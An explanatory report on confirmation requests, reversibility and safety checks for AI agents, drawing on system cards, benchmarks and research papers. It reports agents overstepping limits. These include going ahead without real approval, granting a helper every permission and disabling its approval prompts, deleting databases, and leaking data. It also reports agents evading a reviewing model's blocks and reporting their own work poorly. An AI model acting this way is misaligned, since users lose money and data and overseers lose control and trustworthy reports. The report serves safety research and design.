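According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have. The company considers this an underimate because the test counted many correct cases as failures. If the 91.0% figure were accurate and errors were independent, an agent that should ask ten times would have about a 61% chance of skipping at least one request. The agent did much better on actions that OpenAI classed as critical, scoring 100% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions (such as who can open a document), and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

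OpenAI's newer tests measure how often something goes wrong, rather than how often the agent asks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tasks in workplace software such as email, browsers and sales tools. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran four models with and without a written confirmation policy, which lists when the agent must stop and ask.

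| Model | All unintended outcomes, without policy | With policy | Unauthorised transactions, without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

For Sol, the policy prevented about four-fifths of unauthorised transactions. This is good evidence that telling an agent to ask can reduce harm, not just slow it down. The policy made less difference to Astra, which OpenAI had already trained to be careful with consequential actions. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions 4.3% of the time. The tests are deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

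The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred 4.3% of the time without it and 4.5% with it. This may be because an agent will not ask about a disclosure if it does not detect that it is disclosing anything.

An agent also has to wait for the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which other language models simulated every tool and website. Astra tried to ask permission for certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its written reasoning shows that it knew the messages were automated. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently with a real user. Still, a written policy relies on the model to obey it, whereas software outside the model can hold back a payment until a person has responded.

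Permission can also expire or change. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which what they were allowed to do often changed without explicit notice. Monitors flagged moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. Dots did better when the change was explicit, passing all 17 of those test cases. A user who approves one purchase may therefore need to say that the approval doesn't cover the next one.

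In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Live Science, the company's tests had found that the model had problems keeping to its assigned task and seeking authorisation before certain actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points or in how it reported its work to the user. Good reporting matters for confirmation because a user who is asked to approve an action often has only the agent's description to go on. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to hold back a product over this problem, though GPT-6.1 Astra did not necessarily ask less often than its predecessor, since the company may have raised its standard after the summer's incidents.

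### Recognising a high-risk action

All of this assumes that an action's importance is apparent before anyone takes it. A system that asks about every click doesn't need to make this judgement, but one that asks selectively does. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested how well language models can do this on real websites. They defined three levels of risk:

- **SAFE** actions have only trivial effects that the user can undo at once. Examples are following a link, using a search bar, and typing a review without submitting it.
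- **LOW** actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as logging out, changing the language or adding an item to a basket.
- **HIGH** actions have significant or irreversible consequences, may affect other people, or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Examples are posting a review, sending an email, deleting an account and scheduling a test drive.

In the flight example, opening the fare conditions would be SAFE, selecting a fare LOW, and paying HIGH. The agent would ask before buying either fare, even though the user could cancel the Flex ticket for €30.

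Trained annotators had to pass a qualification test before they could label actions. Each was assigned a website and had up to an hour to find every action that could change the site's state. For each one, they completed any preliminary steps, such as filling in a form, then recorded the action and its risk level, and the software saved a screenshot. They carried out an action only if they could not otherwise judge its risk, and could correct the label after seeing the result. Three reviewers then checked the labels and screenshots.

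The finished collection has 4,939 actions from 193 websites, and about 22% of the actions are labelled HIGH. Any control that the annotators left unlabelled counted as SAFE by default. This weakens the data for safety purposes, because if an annotator and the reviewers overlooked a risky button, a model trained on the data would learn to treat it as safe.

Zheng and colleagues gave models a page, a proposed action and the three definitions, and asked for the action's risk level. The key measure is recall, the share of HIGH actions that the model labels as HIGH. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had recall between 26% and 51%, depending on the test and on whether it received the page as text or a screenshot. More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught fewer HIGH actions with extended reasoning than without it in six of eight comparisons.

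The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 1,982 labelled actions and tested it on four sets of actions that were not in the training data.

| What was new in the test | Actions | Recall of HIGH actions before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the actions; they were drawn from the same pool as the training data | 495 | 20.2% | 83.2% |
| The websites, though of familiar kinds | 650 | 21.1% | 90.2% |
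| The kinds of website: social media and entertainment | 1,669 | 22.3% | 66.8% |
| The websites, all of them little visited | 143 | 14.0% | 86.0% |

The unweighted average of the four results rose from 19% to 82%. The paper's abstract gives 76% after training, perhaps because that figure gives more weight to the large test on new kinds of website. The result on that test is the most worrying, because the trained model missed a third of the HIGH actions and a web agent will constantly encounter sites its guardrail was not trained on. Zheng and colleagues argue that even 95% recall would be too low for financial and legal commitments, because the agent would take one risky action in 20 without asking.

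Their examples of errors include false alarms close to the commit point. The models tended to rate a "Checkout" button as HIGH, although pressing it may only open the next page. They also flagged intermediate steps of a US passport application, although the user only commits at "Submit". A guardrail that requests confirmation at "Checkout" does so too early, before the user can see the final price and conditions, and may have to request it again at "Pay now". The researchers suggest adding a world model that predicts what a button will do, which would combine rehearsal with confirmation.

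These results come from models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better on the same test. The closest measurement since then is OpenAI's test of Auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's proposed actions. OpenAI took records of its employees' dots at work and edited them so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the user's approval. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories, including financial commitments and unauthorised messages. The reviewer generally caught them, but did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission, which is when asking the user is most valuable. Unlike WebGuard's test, this one covers whether the user allowed an action, not how serious the action is.

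### How many requests this would mean

An agent could ask a person before every irreversible action without being a nuisance if such actions are rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates how common they are from 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible.

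The estimate is rough. Anthropic had Claude classify the calls and could not inspect the underlying records because of privacy rules. Some calls may have come from tests with no real effects. Nearly half came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times before publishing anything. A stricter definition, such as Waghmare and Sufi's, would probably also give a higher share.

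If a flight booking takes 30 actions and one of them is a payment, the payment is 3.3% of the actions, about four times Anthropic's average share. But an agent that asked only before the payment would send the user one request instead of 30. Someone who gave an agent ten such errands a day would answer ten questions, which still seems manageable.

This calculation assumes that the software recognises irreversible actions perfectly. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible, and a classifier catches 82% of the irreversible ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others (an assumed rate, for illustration). The user would get about 56 requests, about 50 of them unnecessary. The rarer consequential actions are, the more the false alarms outnumber them. This problem looks smaller in WebGuard's collection, because its annotators were looking for actions that change something, and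 more than a fifth of their examples are labelled HIGH.

False alarms at this rate are plausible. If every click that Dihan and colleagues' software flagged had produced a request, almost two in three requests would have been pointless.

### Approving by habit

The main objection to asking for confirmation is that people stop reading the requests when most of them are harmless. A user who has approved 49 harmless steps may approve the fiftieth without noticing that it pays for a ticket, which gives the agent formal permission for a purchase that nobody considered.

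The best available figures come from Claude Code, where users can turn on a setting that approves everything automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. These figures show that many experienced users choose not to receive requests at all, whether the action is renaming a file or deleting a database. They don't measure how often people approve individual requests without reading them.

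Users may do this because they have learned from experience that the agent is reliable, or because they prefer a different setting from the default, rather than out of carelessness. People who dislike the tool are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

Anthropic argues that these users still supervise the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is the work the agent does between messages from the user). The company concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks people should instead be able to monitor the agent and intervene effectively.

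Being able to interrupt an agent is a good substitute for approving its actions when there is time to correct a mistake. A programmer can test and review code before releasing it, and Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way. But an airline may accept a payment within a second, and interrupting the agent afterwards doesn't recover the money. Everett Lupton, a lawyer quoted by Live Science, points out that nobody can follow every action of an agent that makes many decisions quickly. He recommends requiring approval for sensitive actions, alongside access limits, detailed logs and automatic shutdowns.

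Close supervision is also less common for harder tasks. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. At least a third of the calls in complex tasks therefore had nobody to answer a request.

Designers can respond to habitual approval by having agents ask less often and ask better questions. Agents can ask less often if they work freely inside a sandbox, as Claude Code does. When Claude Code stops on its own initiative, it most often does so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval account for 11%. A choice may hold the user's attention better than a yes-or-no question, because the user has no obvious button to press by habit. In the flight example, the agent could ask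 "Light for €140 with no refund, or Flex for €190 with a €30 cancellation fee?" as soon as it finds the two fares. The user would then learn that the cheaper fare is non-refundable before the agent filled in any forms.

Another response is to let a second model handle routine approval requests. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. It blocks any command it classifies as unsafe and instructs the agent not to try anything similar. The user has fewer questions to answer, but a reviewing model can make mistakes, as the comparable check in Claude Code does.

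The agent may also try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting tasks just after Auto-review had blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempts. This suggests training can teach a model to accept a refusal, at least in the situations tested.

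An agent with enough access may be able to change the approval settings. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past tasks with Astra and simulated tools, and its monitor flagged 34 runs for serious misbehaviour. In one flagged run, the user wanted an hourly helper that would repair failing code and merge the fixes under certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. The user had asked for the helper but had not agreed to give up later approval requests. To prevent this, the approval settings need to be kept where the agent's credentials cannot change them.

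## The case for making actions reversible

A forecast can omit a crucial fact, and a user can approve a purchase without reading the request. Researchers who build operating systems and databases have long dealt with such errors, mostly by assuming that some will get through. They try to make actions easy to undo and to limit the damage from those that aren't. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were early to apply this approach to language agents, in *GoEX*. They doubted that better training alone would solve the problem, partly because an action's real-world effects are so hard to predict.

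They also argue that people judge results better than proposals, just as tasting a cake tells you more than checking the recipe. They concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. The user in Lisbon might overlook a refund condition in a request for approval but notice "non-refundable" on the finished booking, which only helps if the booking can still be cancelled.

### Rollback, compensation and real actions

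The underlying ideas come from databases. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, describes a transaction as a group of actions that must either all take effect or leave no trace. The transaction "commits" when its changes become permanent. Gray, a database researcher at Tandem Computers, sorted the actions inside a transaction into three kinds:

- **Unprotected** actions need no undoing, such as writing to a temporary file.
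- **Protected** actions can and must be undone if the transaction fails. Changing a database record is the usual example.
- **Real** actions cannot be undone once done. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

To make an action protected, the system logs what each record contained before the change. If the transaction fails, the system uses the log to restore the old values, which is called rollback. Gray compares the log to the thread that Theseus followed out of the Labyrinth. Restoring the old values does not undo effects that the transaction has already had outside the records.

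For real actions, the system must log what it intends to do and wait until the transaction commits before doing it. A cash machine built this way dispenses cash only after the bank has recorded the withdrawal.

Once a transaction has committed, it can't be rolled back, and the only remedy is another transaction that makes up for it. An employer that underpays someone, for example, makes a second payment. Gray calls this a compensating transaction and traces it to bookkeeping, where accountants add a correcting entry and never alter the old one. He held the same view 25 years later, saying in The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006) that "you really can't undo the transaction" and can only run a new one that reverses its effects as well as possible. Real actions may allow compensation too, since a bank that dispensed too much cash can still debit the account.

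Gray's example of a hard case is a trip booked through a travel agent. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but the airline, the hotel and the car rental company have each completed a separate one. If the customer cancels, the travel agent cannot roll back the airline's database and has to cancel the reservation instead. Gray proposed that every booking should return the name and details of the action that cancels it, which the travel agent's system would keep in its log. If nothing else works, that action might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

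The flight to London has the same structure. If the payment fails halfway, the airline's database can roll back the seat assignment, but neither the user nor the agent can order a rollback after the sale. With the Flex ticket they have a compensating transaction, which costs €30, but with the Light ticket they have none unless the airline agrees to one. The email to the colleague is a real action, so it should go out last. If the agent sent it first and the bank then declined the card, the colleague would have an itinerary for a flight the agent had not booked.

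### Undo written by the model

GoEX is a program that carries out the actions a language model proposes and tries to keep a way to undo each one. The way to undo an action depends on what it changes.

For calls to online services, GoEX looks in a table for a call that reverses the proposed one. If the table has no entry, GoEX prompts the language model to write a reversing call, and records afterwards whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that this gives no guarantee, and describe their policy as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. That is reasonable for renaming a folder, but for a payment, even one failed reversal is the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent. The table also needs more than the names of calls, because "delete Slack message" reverses "send Slack message" only if it deletes the right number of messages. Developers who need certainty can fill the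 table themselves and restrict the agent to the calls it lists.

For databases, GoEX offers two methods. In the first, the model writes the reverse operation, and GoEX tests it in a container on a small mock database that the model also wrote. In the second, the database leaves the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. This guarantees a rollback, but it slows the database and may make other users wait. Either method would have given the people whose databases GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted a chance to recover them, though the first would have relied on a model's work. For files, GoEX can use Git, a program that stores earlier versions.

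When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits what the agent can access. For example, a user might let it read email but not send any. GoEX decides which passwords to release by searching the user's instruction for the names of services, so a request to send a Slack message releases the Slack password but not the bank password. However, an instruction that mentions the bank only to rule it out might release the bank password too. Patil and colleagues present a design but do not measure how often its reversals succeed.

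### Holding effects back until the task is complete

Later systems borrow more directly from databases. Many use the saga, a pattern from 1987 that splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the plan and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the inputs for these actions, because the model may make them up. A cancellation with an invented booking number would fail or cancel someone else's flight. RAC instead works from a log of what the agent did.

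Compensation cannot undo an email once it has been sent. *Cordon* (2026) therefore holds back a task's external effects until it has checked the task as a whole, then releases or discards them together. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines holding back with compensation. In its example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix lets the reservations through at once because the agent can cancel them, in some cases for a fee. It holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If every step succeeds, Atomix sends the email. If the flight reservation fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

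In one test, agents running on GPT-4.1 handled requests for a simulated retailer while experimenters gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agents completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving stray effects behind. A simpler method that returns to a saved checkpoint and replays the work did about as well, completing 16 of 30, while six other recovery methods completed between 0% and 7%. Atomix had a clearer advantage with messages. It blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should.

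This last result assumes that someone has correctly labelled email as irreversible. Mohammadi and colleagues list correct labels as one condition of their guarantees, and agreeing on labels is hard. Atomix also checks only whether the steps of a task succeeded, not whether the task was a good idea. Every step of buying the Light ticket can succeed even if buying it is a mistake. A developer can add another check just before the commit, where a rule, a world model or a person could intervene.

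Recovery software also has to determine whether an action took effect. Suppose the connection drops just after the agent presses "Pay now" and the agent sees an error. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error does not prove that the action had no effect. If the agent tries again, the user may end up with two tickets. The standard protection is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the server recognise and ignore a repeat. It works only if the airline's server keeps a record of these labels, and nothing on the agent's side can substitute for that record.

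Restoring the agent itself can cause the same mistake. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. If an agent is reset to the moment before it bought a plane ticket, it loses its record of the purchase while the airline keeps the booking, so it may buy the ticket again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, lists such duplicated effects among the known failures. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any form of rollback.

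### Postponing the point of no return

Most of these systems deal with software tools, whose functions a developer can label in advance. On an ordinary web page the agent has only buttons and links. WebOperator, by Dihan and colleagues, is a tree search designed for this setting. It sorts each proposed action into one of four classes:

- **Safe** actions change only temporary things, such as the scroll position or an open menu. Moving to another page also counts as safe.
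- **Destructive** actions change lasting data on the server or in the browser.
- **Terminating** actions end the task.
- **Invalid** actions would cause an error, such as clicking a disabled button. WebOperator rejects these before they reach the browser.

Unlike Koh and colleagues' tree search, WebOperator scores candidate actions before carrying any out. It scores them by how far they would advance a checklist of subgoals and puts them in a queue. It generally takes safe actions first and keeps only the best-scoring destructive action in reserve. It takes that action when the safe ones run out, or sooner if the queue is too full or contains several destructive actions. It then discards every earlier state, because those pages may no longer match the server's data, and starts a new search from the current page.

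When WebOperator retraces its steps in a second tab, it starts from the nearest checkpoint, a page that has its own address and looks the same after a refresh. Before each click, it checks that the button or field is still present and has the same label, value and surroundings.

On the flight site, this order could help the user by accident. If the agent proposed both opening the fare conditions and paying, it would normally open the conditions first. But WebOperator postpones the payment without consulting anyone, and a non-refundable ticket satisfies the checklist just as well as a refundable one.

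The rule for spotting destructive actions raises many false alarms and can also miss real changes. It treats links as safe, and it treats every action as safe if the user is not logged in. It would therefore miss an airline ticket bought as a guest or an anonymous tip to the police. The later check of the network traffic would detect the change, but only after the server has received it.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search. IBM's CUGA agent scores higher on that benchmark, averaging 61.7%. On 129 tasks from 13 live websites, WebOperator completed 63.6%, while AgentOccam completed 48.8%. Only one of these tasks was on Amazon and two were on Booking, so the live test provides little evidence about purchases.

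A further experiment on 155 WebArena tasks added the parts one at a time.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Several candidate actions, no backtracking | 54.8% |
| Plain tree search added | 51.6% |
| Checkpoints and resets after destructive actions added | 51.6% |
| Rule for choosing the next action added | 58.7% |
| Path check in a second tab added | 60.0% |

Plain backtracking made the agent slightly worse. The largest gain, 11 tasks, came with the rule that postpones destructive actions, although that rule also postpones ending the task. Caution about irreversible steps therefore doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks completed. As with WebDreamer, these figures count completed tasks, and nobody recorded how many unwanted changes the agent avoided.

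### Functions instead of buttons

WebOperator has to guess what a button does because the website doesn't declare it. *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites offer agents a set of actions called web verbs. Each is a function with a name, inputs of a fixed type, a structured result and a documented effect. It can also have preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. The site's developers can connect the function to their server, or an outsider can write a script that presses the existing buttons.

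In their prototype, Jiang and colleagues wrote such functions for more than ten websites and report success on all of the more than 100 complex tasks they tested. The main text compares the approach with an ordinary browser agent on only two of these tasks, so the results show that it can work but not how large its advantage is. In one comparison, the task was to rank hotels by their total distance to several museums. The browser agent instead measured a single route through all the museums, which looked plausible but was not the distance requested.

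With typed actions, a site can offer a way to undo an action as part of the function. An airline might provide the following hypothetical functions.

| Function | What it does | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Draft booking | Stores the passenger and the fare, and holds the seat for 20 minutes | Delete the draft, or let it lapse |
| Dry run | Returns the final price and refund terms, and changes nothing | None needed |
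| Confirm booking | Charges the card, if the price and terms still match the dry run | Free cancellation for one hour, then the fare's own rules |

Patil and colleagues suggest the dry run. Cloud services such as Amazon's already let programs test some calls without changing anything, and a website could use the same mechanism to show the user a preview for approval. For the payment page, this would be better than a world model's forecast because the airline's server has the refund terms and doesn't have to predict them. Dry runs of the Light and Flex baskets would return different results, even though the baskets looked identical when the conditions were hidden. A dry run still covers only the information the airline has, which doesn't include the meeting.

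The cancellation period helps with facts that emerge later, but only if someone notices them in time. An hour would be enough if the user reads the confirmation at once, but not if the error takes weeks to appear.

Many agents already use typed tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. MCP tools can include hints that they are read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi note that these hints do not specify how to reverse an action, who may reverse it, what that costs or how long it remains possible. Their format has fields for compensation and for how long an action can be undone. A planning agent could use such fields to choose, for example, a fare it can cancel over one it can't.

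Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that sites may not cooperate, because developers have little time to maintain another interface and some businesses depend on people seeing their pages. They reply that outsiders can write the first functions without the site's help, and that typed functions can still require the user to confirm consequential steps. This is enough for searching and comparing, but an outsider's script can only use the controls a site already has, so it cannot add a cancellation period that an airline does not grant.

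### Where undo runs out

Most tools that change something have effects that are hard or impossible to undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's collection, 203 of the 536 tools do more than read. Their draft labels class 115 of these as irreversible and another 39 as hard to recover, which leaves 49 whose effects someone can undo or compensate for. Sufi often made these labels stricter on review.

Cancelling can also be harder than buying. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a subscription that users can end only by logging in and clicking through several pages meant to keep them subscribed. An agent that can subscribe in three steps may fail to get through those pages.

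Reversibility often costs money as well. The Flex ticket costs €50 more than the Light one and loses €30 if the user cancels. Let q be the probability that the user will have to cancel, for any reason, including a mistake by the agent. The Light ticket costs €140 either way. The average cost of the Flex ticket is

190(1 − q) + 30q = 190 − 160q,

which is below €140 only if q is greater than about 0.31. If the meeting is unlikely to move and the agent rarely makes mistakes, the user should buy the Light ticket. Always choosing the reversible option would be a poor rule, though a user who cannot afford to lose €140 may sensibly pay for the protection.

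Other people's later changes complicate undo even where the software supports it. Gray suggested recording the change instead of the old value. If the log records "one seat fewer" instead of "12 seats before", the system can add the seat back without erasing a sale made in the meantime. This works for sums, but Gray did not know how far it could be extended. For text files, Waghmare and Sufi tried merging the restored version with a second writer's later edits. The merge kept both when the edits were in different paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises the same difficulty for agents working at the same time, since undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

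Messages are the clearest example of the limits of reversibility. Some email programs let the sender take back a message for a short time, but only by delaying when it is sent, which is how Gray treats real actions. The delay gives the user a chance to notice a wrong address, but it doesn't help once the recipient has read the message.

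## Are simulated outcomes accurate enough for a safety decision?

Rehearsing an irreversible action can prevent a mistake only if the forecast includes the facts the decision depends on. A forecast can be right about what the page will show, what will change on the server, or whether anyone has permitted the change, and still be wrong about the others.

*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent about to install a software update from an unverified source. The world model predicts that the installation will succeed. This may be correct about the screen and the computer's files, but it omits that nobody has verified the source. The policy prohibits the installation for that reason, so a check based only on the prediction would wrongly allow it. This is a false-safe prediction, like the airline confirmation page that leaves out the refund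 terms.

### What the forecasts describe

Most web world models predict what the page will look like. WebDreamer prompts its model to describe changes on the page, such as elements that appear, disappear or have new content, according to the prompt reproduced in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026). *DynaWeb*'s model also predicts visible changes, from a partial view of the site. Neither model is set up to predict what the server stores or whether the user has agreed to it.

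Even when predicting only the page that follows a click, models can give different forecasts that all sound reasonable. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) compares three forecasts for a click on "Catalog" in a shop's administration pages. One model predicted a new section with product listings, categories or inventory options. WebDreamer predicted that the product list would gain more columns, and WebWorld wrote out a complete new page.

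Some tests reward a model for believable output, which may still be wrong. In one of Xiao and colleagues' tests of WebWorld, for example, a judge decides which of two pages is more believable. In their instructions for collecting training data, the researchers also list the model's biggest weaknesses as losing earlier context and failing to track the interface's state. On a booking site, such a model might lose the fare the agent selected three pages earlier.

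Changes on the server are easy to predict if someone has written down the rules. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) generates artificial websites in which every action has explicit preconditions and effects, so the current state and the action determine the next state. A real airline's server also follows rules, but the agent cannot read them, so the world model has to infer them from web pages.

### Where text world models are reliable

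*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models predict the next state in five text-based environments. The researchers trained two small models on recorded interactions and compared them with seven general models that had seen only three examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the real response.

| Environment | What happens in it | Best general model | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
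|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | Science experiments | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | Text adventures | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | Shopping on a simulated site | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | Calls to software tools | 0.0% | 48.9% |

The TextWorld figures are probably too low, because the same state can have several correct descriptions. The trained model did best in household tasks and science experiments, where fixed rules govern a limited set of states.

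In these two environments, the researchers also gave the model a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. A web agent lacks this advantage. The equivalent for the flight would be access to the airline's seat inventory and fare rules. The near-perfect scores show that a model can learn how an environment works when it has the relevant facts. In WebShop, which is closer to a real errand, about one prediction in five was wrong.

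Li and colleagues also tested whether whole sequences of actions planned in the world model work in the actual environment. An agent completed tasks inside the world model, and its actions were then replayed in the actual environment. In WebShop, GPT-4o completed 29.4% of tasks when it worked in the environment directly, but only 16.5% when it planned in the world model, or about 56% as many. The main problem was that the world model could not reproduce the shop's varied search results. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio of the two success rates rose to nearly 100%.

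This suggests that an agent should look up as much as it safely can before it rehearses. On the airline's site, it could open the fare conditions, which changes nothing, before predicting what the payment would do. Starting from real facts also leaves fewer steps to simulate, which helps because WebDreamer's forecasts became less useful beyond one step.

World models are less reliable for agents that behave differently from those in the training data. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini made plans in a world model trained on GPT-4o's actions, the plans often failed in the actual environment. In SciWorld, they succeeded only 49% as often as GPT-4o-mini's direct attempts. Training the world model on actions from a mixture of agents raised this to 81%. A safety check especially needs accurate forecasts of what mistaken and unusual actions will do, but training data from a capable agent contains relatively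 few such actions.

One experiment in WebShop resembles a safety decision quite closely, because checking out ends the task and cannot be undone. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the world model predicted success. All seven agents completed more tasks, but the gains varied. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4o's completion rate rose from 29.4% to 36.7%. GPT-5's rose from 51.0% to 53.8% with up to four checks, but reached only 51.5% with up to 50. They explain that repeated checks change the agent's context and therefore its behavior.

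The experiment shows that a forecast can catch some purchases that would fail the task, but it would not catch the Light ticket, which fulfils the instruction.

### What a model cannot know from a page

Even a better model can only guess at facts that are missing from the page, such as refund conditions in a collapsed section or whether seats will sell out before the click. The page may also not show that the card has reached its limit, or that the user already has a booking for that day. The airline may have moved the final button or revised its cancellation rules since the model was trained.

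A model usually fills these gaps with typical details. This works well on average but badly in exceptional cases, where many accidents begin. In an example from *False Prophets*, a command-line script is supposed to clean up a project folder. The world model predicts the result as if a commonly available setting pointed to that folder. On the real machine the setting does not exist, so the script deletes system files.

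The study behind that example tested two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, on 700 short scripts written to be hard to predict. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exact output only 5% of the time when the result depended on live conditions outside the script, such as the state of the network. In one case it described a network connection as active because that is normal, but the test machine had no such connection. It was right 41% of the time when the result depended on recent changes to a tool.

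Qwen-AgentWorld was also much less accurate on scripts that failed. Every script ends with a code that indicates success or a type of error. The model predicted this code correctly for 97% of the scripts that succeeded, but for only 4 of the 13 that ended in an error. Thirteen is a small sample, but the model was also correct for only 49% of the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory. WebWorld had a similar bias toward predicting success on web pages. A model with this bias is a poor safety check, because the check is most useful when something is about to go wrong.

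These rates come from deliberately difficult scripts, so they do not measure how often a forecast about an airline's site would be wrong. But such forecasts have the same underlying limitation, because neither a script nor a web page contains everything that affects the result. The researchers recommend giving the world model current facts where possible and generating several forecasts to see whether they agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but ten forecasts made from the same page can all omit the same refund condition, so agreement is weaker evidence of safety.

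### Plausible forecasts and wrong decisions

SafeWebWorld, the test set that Hu and colleagues built, measures directly whether models can make the safety decision. Each case contains the user's goal, a written policy, the current state of the page and a proposed action. The model has to forecast the result, state the evidence relevant to safety, rate the risk, and choose one of three decisions:

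- **EXECUTE** if the policy permits the action without further authorisation.
- **ASK** if someone first has to clarify what the user wants, who has authority or how far a permission extends.
- **BLOCK** if the policy prohibits the action, even if the user would confirm it.

If the policy required the user's agreement for non-refundable tickets, the right decision for the Light fare would be ASK.

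The test set has 3,000 cases. In 600 of them the action is safe, and the other 2,400 are divided equally among five families of risk:

- **Prompt injection and task hijacking**, directed against the user's goal or the policy.
- **Transaction and permission abuse**, such as unauthorised payments, subscriptions and grants of access.
- **Malicious downloads and redirects**, such as software from an untrusted source.
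- **Phishing and credential theft**, where an unverified site requests a password or proof of identity.
- **Data exfiltration and unintended disclosure**, where private information goes to someone who should not have it.

The correct decision is ASK in 409 of the unsafe cases and BLOCK in 1,991.

Hu and colleagues first examined whether the forecasts were plausible. Ten openly available models each made forecasts for the same 300 cases, producing 3,000 forecasts. A human reviewer, with help from an AI system, compared each forecast with an expected outcome written for the test and judged 86.1% of the forecasts plausible. The share was 86.5% for actions that should not have gone ahead unchecked and 84.5% for safe ones, so a plausible forecast does not indicate that an action is safe. Nobody carried out the actions, so the 86.1% figure does not measure how many forecasts would have come true.

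The models' decisions on all 3,000 cases varied much more. The table's second column shows how often a model chose EXECUTE when it should have asked or blocked, which Hu and colleagues call false-safe execution.

| Model | False-safe execution | Correct when it should ask | Correct when it should block | Correct when it should execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B | 0.08% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
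| WebWorld-8B | 7.00% | 0.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| WebWorld-32B | 5.17% | 40.6% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.00% | 78.2% | 58.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79% | 74.3% | 74.5% | 100.0% |

A model could achieve a false-safe execution rate of 0% by blocking every action, but it would be useless. The 600 safe cases are included to identify such a model.

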